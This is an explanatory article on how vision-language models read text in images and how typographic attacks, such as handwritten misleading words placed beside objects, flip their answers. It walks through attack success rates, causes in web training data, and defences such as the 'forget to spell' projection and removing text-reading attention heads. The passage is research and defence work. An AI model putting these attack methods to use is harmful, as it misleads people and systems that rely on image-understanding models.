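# How vision-language models combine text read from images with what they see, and how misleading text changes their answers

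## Background: how images and words enter one model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that processes images and text together. People use VLMs to caption photographs, search picture collections with a typed description, answer questions about a scene and extract figures from scanned documents. These models also read words in the picture, such as shop signs, labels or a note on a desk. Those words usually help, but when they contradict the scene, the model may answer based on the words instead.

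*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of photographs of objects beside notes with handwritten words on them. The paper uses a photograph of a clock beside a note that reads "taxi" to illustrate how two families of model respond. A contrastive model, which scores how well an image and a caption match and writes no text, assigned 12.4% to the caption "clock" and 87.6% to "taxi". A generative VLM is a language model that receives an image and writes an answer. Given the options (a) clock and (b) taxi, it answered (a) when the researchers had painted over the word in the colour of the note, and (b) when the word was legible.

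The clock was fully visible in both versions of the image. Understanding how four letters can affect the model's answer more than the clock does requires tracing both through the vision encoder, the network that turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers) for the rest of the model.

### From patches to a summary of the image

The usual vision encoder is a vision transformer. The transformer was originally designed for text, which it processes as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. They cut each image into equal squares and treated each square as a token.

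Cutting an image of H by W pixels into patches of P by P pixels gives N = HW/P² patches. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, OpenAI's contrastive model. Its best version cuts a 336-pixel square image into 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 patches, each 14 pixels square. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. A learned matrix converts these values into a vector of fixed length (1,024 numbers in the "Large" size of vision transformer), and the encoder adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position, producing a patch token.

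The grid does not depend on what the picture contains. A letter on the note may be split across two patches, and one patch may contain half a letter and part of the clock's rim. At this stage, nothing in the model corresponds to a character or a word.

The encoder adds one extra vector, the class token, to the patch tokens. This token starts from the same learned values for every image, so attention heads must bring in everything it holds about a particular image from the patch tokens. By the last layer, it has become the summary of the image.

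An attention head moves information from some tokens to others. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the steps. From each token's current vector x the head computes three others, a query, a key and a value, each through its own learned matrix. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key gives a score. A softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one, converts token i's scores into weights A(i,j). The head then averages the value vectors with those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to token i:

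output for token i = W_O · Σ_j A(i,j) · W_V · x_j

A head's queries and keys determine which positions it attends to, and its value and output matrices separately determine what it copies from them. If a head's query at the class token matches the keys of patches that contain lettering, the head will add whatever its value matrix extracts from those patches to the summary of the image. ViT-Large has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so 384 heads could in principle do something like this.

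After the attention heads, each layer applies a small feed-forward network, or MLP, to every token separately. No layer replaces the vector it receives. Each one adds its output to it, and the running sum at a token's position is the residual stream. Leaving out a normalisation step, one layer amounts to

z′ = z + Attention(z), then z″ = z′ + MLP(z′).

In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) write CLIP's final image vector as a sum of the class token's starting value, a term for each MLP, and a term for every combination of layer, attention head and patch. Researchers can then calculate how much one head, drawing on the patches of the note, added to the match with the caption "taxi". Much of what they know about how CLIP reads text in images relies on this decomposition.

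### Choosing between captions

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which output vectors in the same space. Radford and colleagues trained them on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. Within each batch, training moved the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. This procedure doesn't specify which image features the model should use. Radford and colleagues list OCR (optical character recognition, or converting pictured characters into text) among the abilities CLIP learned during training.

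To classify a picture, one writes each candidate label into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and encodes the resulting captions. CLIP compares the image vector u with each caption vector v by cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the two lengths:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

It multiplies the similarities by a scale s and puts them through a softmax. For two captions this reduces to

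p(taxi) = 1 / (1 + e^(−sΔ)), where Δ = cos(image, "taxi") − cos(image, "clock").

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the image has a cosine of 0.25 with the taxi caption and 0.23 with the clock caption. Multiplying the lead of 0.02 by a scale of 100 gives an exponent of 2. Since e² is about 7.4, the odds are 7.4 to 1, and the model assigns 88% to the taxi caption and 12% to the clock caption. That is almost exactly the split for the photographed clock. The scale starts at about 14 (a "temperature" of 0.07) and can rise to at most 100 during training, but the paper doesn't give its final value. At the starting scale, the same lead would give 57% to 43%.

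So a figure like 88% is weak evidence that the image vector no longer represents the clock. A small shift towards "taxi" is enough to produce it, and the vector may lie almost as close to "clock" as before. The softmax also compares only the captions it is given, which did not include "a clock next to a note".

### From an image to a written answer

A generative VLM has to pass the encoder's output to a language model. Vo's introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) divides such systems into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that fuses the two. According to *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026), recent models have converged on using a pretrained vision encoder to supply vectors and a pretrained language model to generate text conditioned on them.

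A connector sits between the image encoder and the language model. It converts the encoder's outputs into vectors of the width the language model uses, called image tokens. A connector can be a single matrix, a small MLP, or a resampler, in which a fixed set of learned queries attends to the patches and returns a fixed, usually much smaller, number of vectors. As with text alone, the language model then predicts the next token from everything before it, which now includes the image tokens.

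The open-weight family Qwen3-VL is a typical case. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists three modules: an encoder of the SigLIP-2 type (SigLIP is a contrastive model like CLIP), an MLP that merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder outputs into one image token, and the language model. A 24 × 24 grid of patches would give 144 image tokens. The language model therefore receives a grid of image tokens instead of the single summary vector that CLIP produces, and the note and the clock occupy different places in that grid.

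Designs differ in where visual information enters the model. The simplest puts all image tokens into the input sequence alongside the typed question. In the notation of *CoME-VL* (2026), self-attention runs over all N_t + N_v tokens, where N_t is the number of text tokens and N_v the number of visual tokens. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) places Phi-4-multimodal and InternVL3.5 in this group. The drawback is that the sequence can become long. Small print needs high resolution, which produces many tokens, and each token adds computation at every layer.

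*DeepStack* (2024) introduced a way round this. The model takes a coarse view of the image at its input and adds finer features to the same token positions after each of several early layers:

new state = Layer(old state) + extra visual features

The sequence stays the same length. With equal sequence lengths, the resulting 7-billion-parameter model beat its counterpart, LLaVA-1.5, by 4.2 points on TextVQA (questions about text in photographs) and by 11.0 points on DocVQA (questions about scanned documents). Qwen3-VL adapts this idea by taking extra features from three intermediate levels of the vision encoder and feeding them into the first three layers of the language model.

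Two models built this way can use the extra entries differently, so the design is a poor guide to which entries carry a word. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue and gave the new version to only some of the entries. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers about the object changed when only the later entries received the blue version, and 5% changed when only the input received it. In Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, recolouring the object only at the input changed 65–74% of answers, and recolouring it only at the later entries changed none. When the researchers degraded the image at every entry and then restored only the later ones, Qwen3-VL-32B recovered none of its lost accuracy at reading short text, although it recovered nearly all of its lost accuracy on the orientation of stripes.

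Cross-attention lets a language model use an image without placing it in the text sequence. *Flamingo* (2022) inserts cross-attention layers into a frozen language model, one before every block in its smallest version and one before every seventh block in its 80-billion-parameter version. In these layers, the queries come from the text tokens, and the keys and values come from the image. Visual information enters the language model only through these layers, which add it to the residual streams of the text tokens.

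A few recent models have no separate image encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter version that multiplies each 48 × 48-pixel patch by one matrix and feeds the result directly into the language model. The larger Gemma 4 models use a 550-million-parameter encoder. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) gave the 12-billion-parameter model the same images with a matching caption, a wrong caption or no caption. The vectors at the image positions hardly differed across the three conditions until layer 12 of 48, so the early layers seem to process the picture much as a separate encoder would.

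Removing the vision encoder may hurt reading more than any other ability. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compared a variant without an encoder to one with an encoder trained from scratch. The encoder-free variant scored 18.0 against 35.6 on DocVQA, a set of questions about documents, but 47.8 against 51.0 on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes. With enough training, however, a model can read well without an encoder. The encoder-free Gemma scores 88.4 on questions about infographics, and the 26-billion-parameter Gemma with an encoder scores 89.3.

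None of these designs includes a separate OCR program. The models learn to read during training, and the same weights process the letters of "taxi" and the face of the clock. Qwen3-VL's developers assembled about 30 million OCR training examples. Specialised OCR models proposed the labels, and an earlier Qwen model refined them. The finished model produces no intermediate transcript that a developer could inspect or filter, and it has no switch that turns reading off. A product can run an OCR tool alongside its VLM, but the model then receives the tool's output as ordinary typed text.

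### What counts as a typographic attack

A typographic attack is readable text placed in an image that misleads a model about what the image shows. Westerhoff and colleagues describe it as "human-readable text with misleading semantics". Text that appears in the pictured scene, such as on signs and labels, is called scene text. Most scene text is good evidence of what the image shows, since a car with a "taxi" sign on its roof is usually a taxi. Users want models to read this text, and typographic attacks exploit that ability.

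A typographic attack differs from the better-known adversarial perturbation, in which an attacker computes tiny changes to many pixels, usually using the model's gradients. People can't see those changes. An attacker can make a typographic attack with a pen and no access to the model, and anyone looking at the picture can see it. The vulnerability is also awkward to remove for a different reason. Developers train models to read on purpose, whereas a perturbation exploits a sensitivity that no developer intended.

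Misleading text in the typed prompt reaches the model by a different route from misleading text in the image. If a user types "this is a taxi", the sentence reaches the language model as text tokens, without passing through the vision encoder. If the same sentence is on a note in the image, it arrives as pixels, and according to Steinberg and Gal, the model must extract it from visual representations before it can influence the answer. Only generative VLMs can receive misleading text by both routes, because a contrastive model compares images with captions and has no prompt.

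### Probes, ablation and patching

Three methods recur in research on where a model reads. They support conclusions of different strength.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, for example to tell from the vectors at layer 10 which word is on the note. If the probe succeeds, the information can be recovered from those vectors with a weighted sum, though the model may not use it. If the probe fails, the model may still store the information in a less direct form.

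To ablate a component, researchers set its output to zero or to its average over many images and measure which behaviour changes. A drop in accuracy shows that the model was relying on the component, but the size of the drop depends on what replaces it. When Du and colleagues blanked the image at the input entry of IBM's Granite Vision, accuracy on questions about object attributes fell from 73.27% to 11.66% with zeros, but only to 69.77% with average features. In the original DeepStack model, accuracy was instead lower with averages (29.35%) than with zeros (76.05%). The result also depends on which paths the researcher cuts. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all MLPs to CLIP's output with their averages, and accuracy in the ViT-L version fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Later layers still received the MLPs' real outputs, so this does not show that the model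 can do without the MLPs. An ablation of components thought to be involved in reading also needs a control, such as removing the same number of components at random.

Activation patching replaces activations from one input with those from another and tests whether the answer changes accordingly. One could run a model on the clock with the word "taxi" and again with a blank note, then copy the activations at one layer from the second run into the first. If the answer returns to "clock", the word's influence passed through those activations. Unlike a probe, this gives evidence that the model used the information. But the copy also transfers everything else stored there, and an image-patch token in a late layer holds information from all over the image. If patching changes nothing, the result is ambiguous, because the word may have reached the answer by another route.

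## Why image encoders learn to read, and how words and objects come to share a representation

CLIP's training rewards the image encoder for anything that helps match an image to the right caption in a batch. Because captions on the web often repeat words visible in the image, the encoder can learn to read without being explicitly trained to. For example, a bookshop's photograph of a cover usually comes with the book's title.

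The training loss shows how much reading can be worth. For an image with vector u_i, captions with vectors v_j and a scale s, it is

loss_i = −log [ e^(s·cos(u_i, v_i)) / Σ_j e^(s·cos(u_i, v_j)) ]

Suppose a batch contains ten book covers and the encoder represents each only as a book. The ten captions then match each cover equally well, so the correct one gets at most a tenth of the probability, and the loss for each cover can't fall below ln 10, or about 2.3. An encoder that extracts even a few letters of the title can break the tie.

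### How often captions repeat visible words

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so the measurements come from LAION, a public collection of web images and captions. For *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023), Lin, He and colleagues ran an OCR model over the 1.99 billion images in the LAION-2B version. They found text in 54.6% of the images, and a third of all images shared at least one exact word with their caption. Of all the caption words, 15.4% appeared exactly in the image. Including near-matches, to allow for OCR misspellings, raises that share to 30.5%, which is the basis for the paper's headline figure of 30%.

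Word matching doesn't show whether the scene also fits the caption. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) judged this by hand for 500 LAION pairs in *T-MARS*. In 20.7% of them, the text was the only thing in the picture that matched the caption. In another 19.1%, both the text and the scene matched, as when a wine bottle labeled "vintage" is captioned "vintage wine". With a sample of 500, these percentages have a margin of error of three or four points. If OpenAI's data was similar, a batch of 32,768 pairs would contain nearly 6,800 that an encoder could match only by reading.

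LAION probably overstates how often captions on the web repeat text from their images. Its compilers used OpenAI's CLIP to discard pairs with a similarity below about 0.28, and CLIP favours pairs whose caption matches text in the image. Lin and colleagues showed this by painting over the words that captions repeated, which lowered the average similarity from 0.336 to 0.299. Painting over random areas of similar shape left it at 0.334. When CLIP multiplies similarities by 100, its maximum, that difference of 0.035 cuts a caption's odds against a rival caption by a factor of about 30. In CC12M, which was filtered without CLIP, only 6.2% of caption words appear exactly in the image.

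These figures show that models could learn to read from their training data, and retraining experiments give better evidence that they do. Lin and colleagues trained new contrastive models on LAION subsets of equal size. With 12 million image-caption pairs, a vision transformer trained only on images without detected text correctly classified 37.0% of photographs in ImageNet, which sorts objects into 1,000 categories. Accuracy was 31.4% after training on a random selection of pairs and 12.9% after training on images with text. But the models trained on images with text were the best at matching a picture of a word to the typed word.

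Training on images whose visible text repeats their captions harms object recognition, while other text in the images does little harm. With 3 million training pairs, a model trained on images containing text that their captions never repeated scored 19.3% on ImageNet, close to the 20.4% of a model trained on randomly selected pairs. When every caption word was visible in the image, accuracy was 1.2%. Maini and colleagues masked the text in a pool of 64 million pairs and removed the half whose captions then matched the images worst. This raised ImageNet accuracy from 20.4% to 25.8%.

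Lin and colleagues also trained a larger model on 107 million pairs with no detected text in the images. Its average similarity between a picture of a word and the same word typed was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. The smaller dataset does not explain this, since a model trained on 128 million unfiltered pairs reached 0.268. The filtered model read badly but recognised objects fairly well, scoring 52.6% on ImageNet against CLIP's 63.3%. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) likewise attributes the success of typographic attacks to captions that repeat words visible in the image.

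Image encoders learn to read late in training. For *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* (2025), Park, Chun and colleagues saved 32 checkpoints from each of three CLIP training runs and tested whether the models could match an image of a written sentence to the typed sentence. Object recognition improved from the start. Sentence matching stayed near chance until about 200 million training samples and then rose steeply, whether the full run was 256 million samples or 1.28 billion. Across 114 public models of various designs, the ability appeared at around 40% accuracy on ImageNet. The test counts only first-place matches, which can make a gradual improvement look sudden, but the delay relative to object recognition is clear. Park and colleagues suggest that the contrastive loss favours general meaning first and symbols later. This is consistent with the book-cover case,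 because an encoder has to recognise books as books before telling one book from another becomes the main way to lower the loss.

### Neurons for a thing and its name

Researchers knew that CLIP could read before they had measured the captions. Alec Radford, who developed the model, noticed it first. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) then studied neurons in the image encoder in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, using versions of CLIP with a convolutional network instead of a vision transformer. To characterise a neuron in the last convolutional layer, they collected the images that activated it most and generated others to activate it as strongly as possible.

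One neuron in CLIP responded to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comic-book drawings of the character, and to a picture of the word "spider". In an older network trained to classify objects, a neuron for human faces responded to photographs but not noticeably to drawings or text. Goh and colleagues compared the CLIP neuron to a human brain cell that neuroscientists found in 2005, which responded to photographs of Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name.

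The neurons mostly responded to a topic more than to a single object. A "yellow" neuron responded to the colour and to the written words "banana" and "lemon". In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reported that a finance neuron responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Goh and colleagues judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons interpretable, though that figure depends on who does the labelling. They also found neurons for letter patterns, such as one that responded to strings close to "-ing", and suggested that these neurons help the model with words it can't fully read.

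Written words therefore activate some of the same neurons as the things they name, so adding text to an image can mislead the model. OpenAI stuck a label reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP classified the picture as an iPod. When Goh and colleagues overlaid "iPod" eight times on a photograph of a meerkat, the classifier gave 95.5% to "iPod" and 0.2% to "meerkat". As with the clock and the "taxi" note, neither result shows that the encoder had lost information about the pictured object.

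A more systematic test overlaid words on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, again eight times each. The word "trash" changed the model's label to waste container for 95.4% of them, "shark" changed it to great white shark for 62.2%, "meow" to Siamese cat for 46.5%, and "$$$" to piggy bank for 36.4%. The researchers had searched for words that worked well, so these rates are weak evidence of how well an arbitrary word would work.

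The test is informative because its classifier is a linear probe trained on ImageNet photographs and their category numbers, without captions. If the classifier matched images to captions, the word "shark" in a picture could match the caption "shark" by spelling alone. With the probe, the word "meow" can push an image towards "Siamese cat" only by activating features that photographs of Siamese cats also activate. Some ImageNet photographs contain writing, which could explain the result for "iPod", but few photographs of cats include the word "meow".

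Images of words with related meanings also produced similar activations. Goh and colleagues rendered English words as images, recorded the activations for each one, and subtracted the average over 10,000 words to remove what all images of black text on white have in common. The nearest neighbours of "France" included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis", which is spelled similarly. Word-vector arithmetic such as king − man + woman = queen worked in some cases, but only after they masked the neurons that respond to letter patterns. This suggested that the encoder represents spelling and meaning in partly different places.

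### Written labels against altered pixels

The 95.5% score for "iPod" suggests that text might override everything else in an image. Fort tested this in *Pixels still beat text*, a blog post from March 2021, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. CLIP classified 87.37% of the 10,000 test images correctly. When Fort pasted a handwritten label with the correct category onto each image, CLIP classified all of them correctly. Wrong labels typically changed its answer to the written word.

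Fort then computed small changes to the pixels of these labelled images to make CLIP choose a third category. In one example, hard-to-see changes led CLIP to classify a bird labelled "deer" as an automobile with 98% confidence. Adding a new label could change the answer back, and another perturbation could change it again, so the answer depended on which came last. A written label therefore has a large influence on CLIP but doesn't take priority over other changes to the image.

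Fort used the model's gradients to optimise the perturbation, while the label was just handwriting, so the comparison doesn't show that pixels are the stronger evidence in general. Perturbing only the area outside the label worked almost as well as perturbing the whole image (96% for "automobile"), but changes confined to the label often failed. In those cases the bird sometimes gained probability, perhaps because damaging the lettering made the pictured object count for more. These are individual examples, and Fort gives no success rates.

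### Matching photographs with pictures of words

Goh and colleagues had found links between words and objects in individual neurons. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) asked how strong the link is in the whole image vector. Using only CLIP's image encoder, they encoded an image of each category's name in black text on a plain background, then assigned each photograph to the category whose word image had the nearest vector. If the link is strong, a photograph of a playground should be closest to the image of the word "playground".

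This worked for 15.58% of photographs in Places365, a set of 365 kinds of scene, and for 10.58% in ImageNet, compared with 0.27% and 0.1% by guessing. CLIP's training never compares two images, so the link between a photograph and a picture of a word must have formed through the captions, as training moved both photographs of playgrounds and signs reading "playground" towards captions containing that word. This link is much weaker than the one CLIP was trained to make between images and text. When the category names were typed and passed through the text encoder, the same model reached 37.25% on Places365 and 56.72% on ImageNet.

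A second experiment tested whether CLIP can read text that has no meaning. Materzyńska and colleagues rendered 20,000 English words and 20,000 nonsense strings of three to eight random letters as images, then had CLIP match each image to its text. CLIP picked the correct text out of 20,000 options for 76.38% of the real words and 61.77% of the nonsense strings. Few of the nonsense strings can have appeared in its training data, so CLIP must represent spelling in some general way in both its text and image encoders. Familiarity with a word adds only a moderate advantage.

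### One projection for spelling and another without it

If CLIP can handle letters without meaning, its vectors might contain a separate part for spelling. Materzyńska and colleagues looked for this part with a linear projection, a matrix W that maps CLIP's 512-number vectors to shorter ones. They trained W on ImageNet photographs and their labels, pictures of random words or nonsense strings, the same words or strings as typed text, and copies of the photographs with those words or strings written on them.

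For the "learn to spell" projection, the loss rewards matches based on text and penalises matches based on the pictured object. Write L(a, b) for CLIP's usual contrastive loss on the projected vectors of a and b, which is small when matching pairs lie close together. Then

L_spell = L(word picture, string) + L(photo with word, word picture) + L(photo with word, string) − L(photo, label) − L(photo with word, label) − L(photo with word, photo) + γ‖I − WWᵀ‖

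The "forget to spell" projection reverses the first six signs. The last term, with γ = 0.5, pushes the rows of W to be perpendicular and have length one. Such a matrix can discard directions but can't stretch the ones it keeps. Without this term, the "forget to spell" projection's accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 50.37% to 12.89%. The researchers kept only one of the three subtracted terms in the final versions because that worked better.

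The projections tested had between 32 and 512 dimensions. At 512, the size of CLIP's original vectors, W can only rotate them, which leaves the similarities between them unchanged. The spelling projection worked best at 64 dimensions, presumably because it removed differences between pictures that interfere with comparing letters. The "forget to spell" projection worked best at 256. The table gives the share of correct matches for CLIP's original vectors and the two final projections.

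| Match | Original (512) | Learn to spell (64) | Forget to spell (256) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph to object label | 56.72% | 0.19% | 50.37% |
| Photograph with added word to object label | 33.04% | 0.13% | 40.62% |
| Picture of a real word to typed word | 76.27% | 91.89% | 1.39% |
| Picture of a nonsense string to typed string | 61.88% | 88.15% | 0.09% |
| Photograph with added real word to picture of that word | 98.87% | 99.55% | 9.14% |
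| Photograph with added real word to original photograph | 89.97% | 1.21% | 97.84% |

A single matrix separates spelling from object recognition strikingly well. One projection improves spelling but almost eliminates object recognition, and the other does nearly the reverse, though it lowers accuracy on clean photographs by about six points. The separation isn't perfect, because the two matrices come from separate training runs and the loss doesn't make their subspaces perpendicular.

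The bottom two rows of the original column matter for typographic attacks in general. After someone writes a word on a photograph, CLIP's vector still identifies the original photograph 90% of the time and the added word 99% of the time, but accuracy on the object label falls from 57% to 33%. The added word changes which caption CLIP picks, even though the vector still contains information about the picture.

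The spelling projection also worked on photographs of real printed words. On a set of cropped words from natural scenes, with 1,772 words to choose from, its 64 dimensions reached 61.17% accuracy, compared with 63.00% for the full vector. The researchers also used both projections to steer an image generator, which adjusts a picture until CLIP scores it as a good match for a prompt. With the full vectors, prompts such as "peas" and "police" produced pictures containing letters from those words. The "forget to spell" projection removed most of the lettering but left textures that looked like writing.

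Materzyńska and colleagues tested "forget to spell" as a defence on 180 photographs of 20 kinds of object with misleading words attached. Accuracy rose from 49.4% (89 photographs) to 77.2% (139). The projection W was trained only on computer-rendered text, so this tests generalisation, though the test is small and uses only eight attack words. Applying the projection also removes nearly all of CLIP's ability to match written words, even when a user needs it.

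### Why words can be linked to objects and still separable

Image encoders place an image of a written word closer to photographs of the thing it names than to other photographs, but a linear map can remove spelling information while keeping information about objects. Both findings can hold because a small component shared by the word's and the object's vectors is enough to bring them closer together, even if the vectors are otherwise quite different.

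Suppose an invented space has three dimensions, one for spiders and two for letter shapes. A photograph of a spider is (1, 0, 0), a picture of the word "spider" is (0.3, 0.9, 0.3), and a picture of the nonsense word "spiker" is (0, 0.9, 0.4). The two pictures of words have a cosine similarity of 0.95 because they look alike and share most letters. The photograph has a similarity of 0.30 with "spider" and 0 with "spiker", so choosing the word most similar to the photograph gives the right answer. Removing the two letter dimensions leaves the photograph unchanged and erases the spelling differences between the words, but "spider" keeps its value of 0.3 on the spider dimension.

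The same arithmetic accounts for the attacks. If S is the spelling part of the space and R is everything perpendicular to it, the dot product of an image vector u and a caption vector v splits into

u · v = u_S · v_S + u_R · v_R

A note reading "taxi" can raise the match with the caption "taxi" through both terms, because the letters agree and the word activates some taxi features. Removing S removes only the first effect, which may be why "forget to spell" did not stop every attack.

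Materzyńska and colleagues' results suggest that some meaning may remain. When CLIP matches pictures to typed text using the original vectors, it scores 76% on real words and 62% on nonsense strings. After "forget to spell", the scores fall to 1.39% and 0.09%, a ratio of about fifteen to one. A version trained without any penalty on spelling scored 8.47% and 0.50%. Since nonsense strings have no meaning, a residue of meaning is the natural explanation for the larger relative lead of real words, though the experiment was not designed to test it.

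Individual neurons, such as the one for Spider-Man, are also consistent with this account. A neuron is one direction in a late layer, and it can respond to both a photograph of something and the word for it, while many other directions respond only to letters. Goh and colleagues found both kinds of direction. *Dyslexify* has since traced the reading to particular attention heads.

Later measurements confirm that models link written text in images more weakly to photographs than to typed text. Park and colleagues tested whole sentences, asking models to match an image of a written caption either to the typed caption or to a photograph of the scene. After training on 1.28 billion samples, the models succeeded more than 70% of the time with typed captions and about 10% with photographs, and the ability to match photographs appeared later in training. A larger encoder raised the success rate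 with photographs to about 20%. Park and colleagues note that the models may often find the match by spotting a single word, so even 20% doesn't show that they understand the sentence.

### Reading without captions

Captions that repeat the words visible in an image are enough to teach an encoder to read, but research since 2025 has found that it can learn much of this ability without any captions.

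In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained encoders on 2 billion web images without captions, and CLIP models on the same images with captions. They attached each frozen encoder to a language model and tested these generative VLMs on questions about text and charts. CLIP was ahead at smaller sizes, but the image-only encoder closed the gap at 7 billion parameters and 8 billion training samples. Training on a higher proportion of images containing text was especially helpful. Many earlier comparisons had used image-only encoders trained on datasets closer to ImageNet, so part of the apparent benefit of captions came from training on images with more text.

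This shows that the encoder's output preserves the letters, but not that the encoder links them to meanings. The connector and the language model, which Fan and colleagues trained afterward, could have learned those links instead.

Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, tested image encoders with no language model attached. They wrote each word on 96 photographs and, from the encoder's vector for each image, subtracted its vector for the same photograph with the lettering scrambled into a texture. They averaged these differences for each word, then subtracted the mean over all words to get one direction per word. In the two largest models of Meta's DINOv3 family, which learn from images without captions or labels, 60% of country names had their capital among the ten nearest of 1,560 other words. The figure was 55% for a small CLIP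 model and 1.7% for an untrained network. Similar spelling can't explain why "germany" lies next to "berlin".

For more than half of 200 category names, the word's direction in DINOv3-H was also closer to photographs of that category than to photographs of any of the other 999 categories. The average similarity between a word and its category was 0.234, almost the same as CLIP's 0.237, and it was 0.230 with only photographs in which no text was detected. CLIP was better at retrieval, ranking the right category in the top ten for 85.5% of words, compared with 64.5% for DINOv3-H. Every image encoder did poorly on synonyms. CLIP scored 20% and DINOv3 at most 10%, while text-only models reached about 70%.

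Model size alone does not produce these links between words and objects. Earlier image-only models with a billion parameters, including the smallest of Fan and colleagues' encoders, showed no such links, and DINOv3-H outperformed its much larger teacher model. The training images may matter more. DINOv3's come mainly from public Instagram posts, where a word often appears beside the thing it names or beside other words on the same topic. Either kind of pairing could take the place of a caption, and Gjølbye and colleagues leave open which one did.

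## The attention heads that carry written words into CLIP's image summary

If a note with the word "taxi" on it changes CLIP's image summary, some attention heads must have carried the word from the patches into the class token. A head that does this is a text-reading head.

Gandelsman and colleagues found a head that likely carries written words by describing each head's output in words. They expressed each head's contribution to the image vector in the space that CLIP shares with captions, so they could compare it with sentences. Their algorithm, TextSpan, starts from 3,498 short image descriptions written by ChatGPT. For each head, it takes the contributions over many images and picks the description whose direction accounts for the most variation among them. It then removes that direction from the contributions and repeats the process. For head 8 in layer 22 of ViT-L, the first five descriptions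 were "A photo with the letter V" and the same sentence with F, D, T and X. Other heads had lists about shapes, colours or the number of objects.

They labelled only the 64 heads in the last four layers, which make most of the direct contribution to the image vector. Replacing the direct contributions of all earlier attention layers with averages hardly changed accuracy on ImageNet. An earlier head could still matter indirectly, by changing what later heads copy. In addition, a list of descriptions shows only what varies in a head's output. To show that a head makes typographic attacks work, researchers have to change the head and check whether CLIP's answer changes.

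### Where the written word appears

In *Dyslexify* (2025), Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues first found the layers at which a written word reaches the class token. They took photographs from ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, and wrote the name of a wrong category at a random place on each one. They trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to predict the pictured object and the other to predict the written word. The models were OpenCLIP versions of CLIP, ranging from ViT-B to the much larger ViT-bigG.

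The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did badly throughout the first half of the network, improved abruptly in the second half, and exceeded 99% accuracy at the last layer of every model. Picking one of 100 known words is much easier than reading an unknown one, and a few letter shapes might be enough to tell them apart. Still, the result agrees with Materzyńska and colleagues' finding that CLIP's image vector identifies an added word 99% of the time.

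Both probes generally became more accurate after an attention layer and less accurate after an MLP. Hufe and colleagues also counted the principal components (the directions along which the vectors vary most) needed to account for 95% of the variation in ViT-B's class token. This number mostly rose after attention layers and fell after MLPs, particularly in layers 3 to 7, which suggests that the MLPs compress or discard information. Hufe and colleagues searched only among attention heads because the attention layers were adding information about the written word to the class token.

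### Finding heads that attend to text

To rank the heads, they measured how much of the attention that the class token gives to patches goes to patches containing text. Their Typographic Attention Score for a head is

T = Σ_x [ Σ_{t in text} A_t(x) / Σ_{all t} A_t(x) ]

Here x runs over the test images, t runs over the patches, and A_t(x) is the weight that the class token gives to patch t. Dividing T by the number of images gives an average share between 0 and 1.

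Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.6 to the class token, 0.1 to a patch of background and 0.3 to a patch of lettering. The score ignores the weight on the class token, so the lettering gets 0.3 of the remaining 0.4, and this image adds 0.75 to the score. A head can therefore score highly even if it usually copies very little from the patches, as long as that little comes mostly from text.

The researchers added text at the bottom centre of 10,000 photographs that had almost no writing in them. Most heads in ViT-B did not attend especially to that area. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all of them in the second half of the network. The word probe began to improve steeply only after the layers that contain these heads.

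A high score makes a head a candidate for removal. The selection procedure goes through the candidates from the highest score down and tests each on the ImageNet-100 training photographs, with and without added words:

- If removing the head, in addition to those already selected, doesn't raise accuracy on photographs with added words, skip it.
- If removing it would bring the total loss on clean photographs to one percentage point or more, stop.
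- Otherwise, add it to the set.
- Stop as well after ten skips in a row.

Removing a head here means setting its output at the class token to zero. It continues to update the patch tokens as before.

The procedure selected 8 heads in ViT-B and 24 to 29 in each of the four larger models. The largest share the paper reports is 10.1%, or 29 of 288 heads in ViT-L. The paper's totals imply 12 heads per layer for every model, but ViT-L has 16 per layer, or 384 in all, which makes its share 7.6%.

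### Shifting attention between the class token and the patches

Zeroing a head removes everything it adds to the class token, which could include more than text. Hufe and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which they changed only where the selected heads took their information from. They set each head's weight on the class token to a chosen value α and rescaled the patch weights to sum to 1 − α:

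new weights = [ α, (1 − α) · A / ΣA ]

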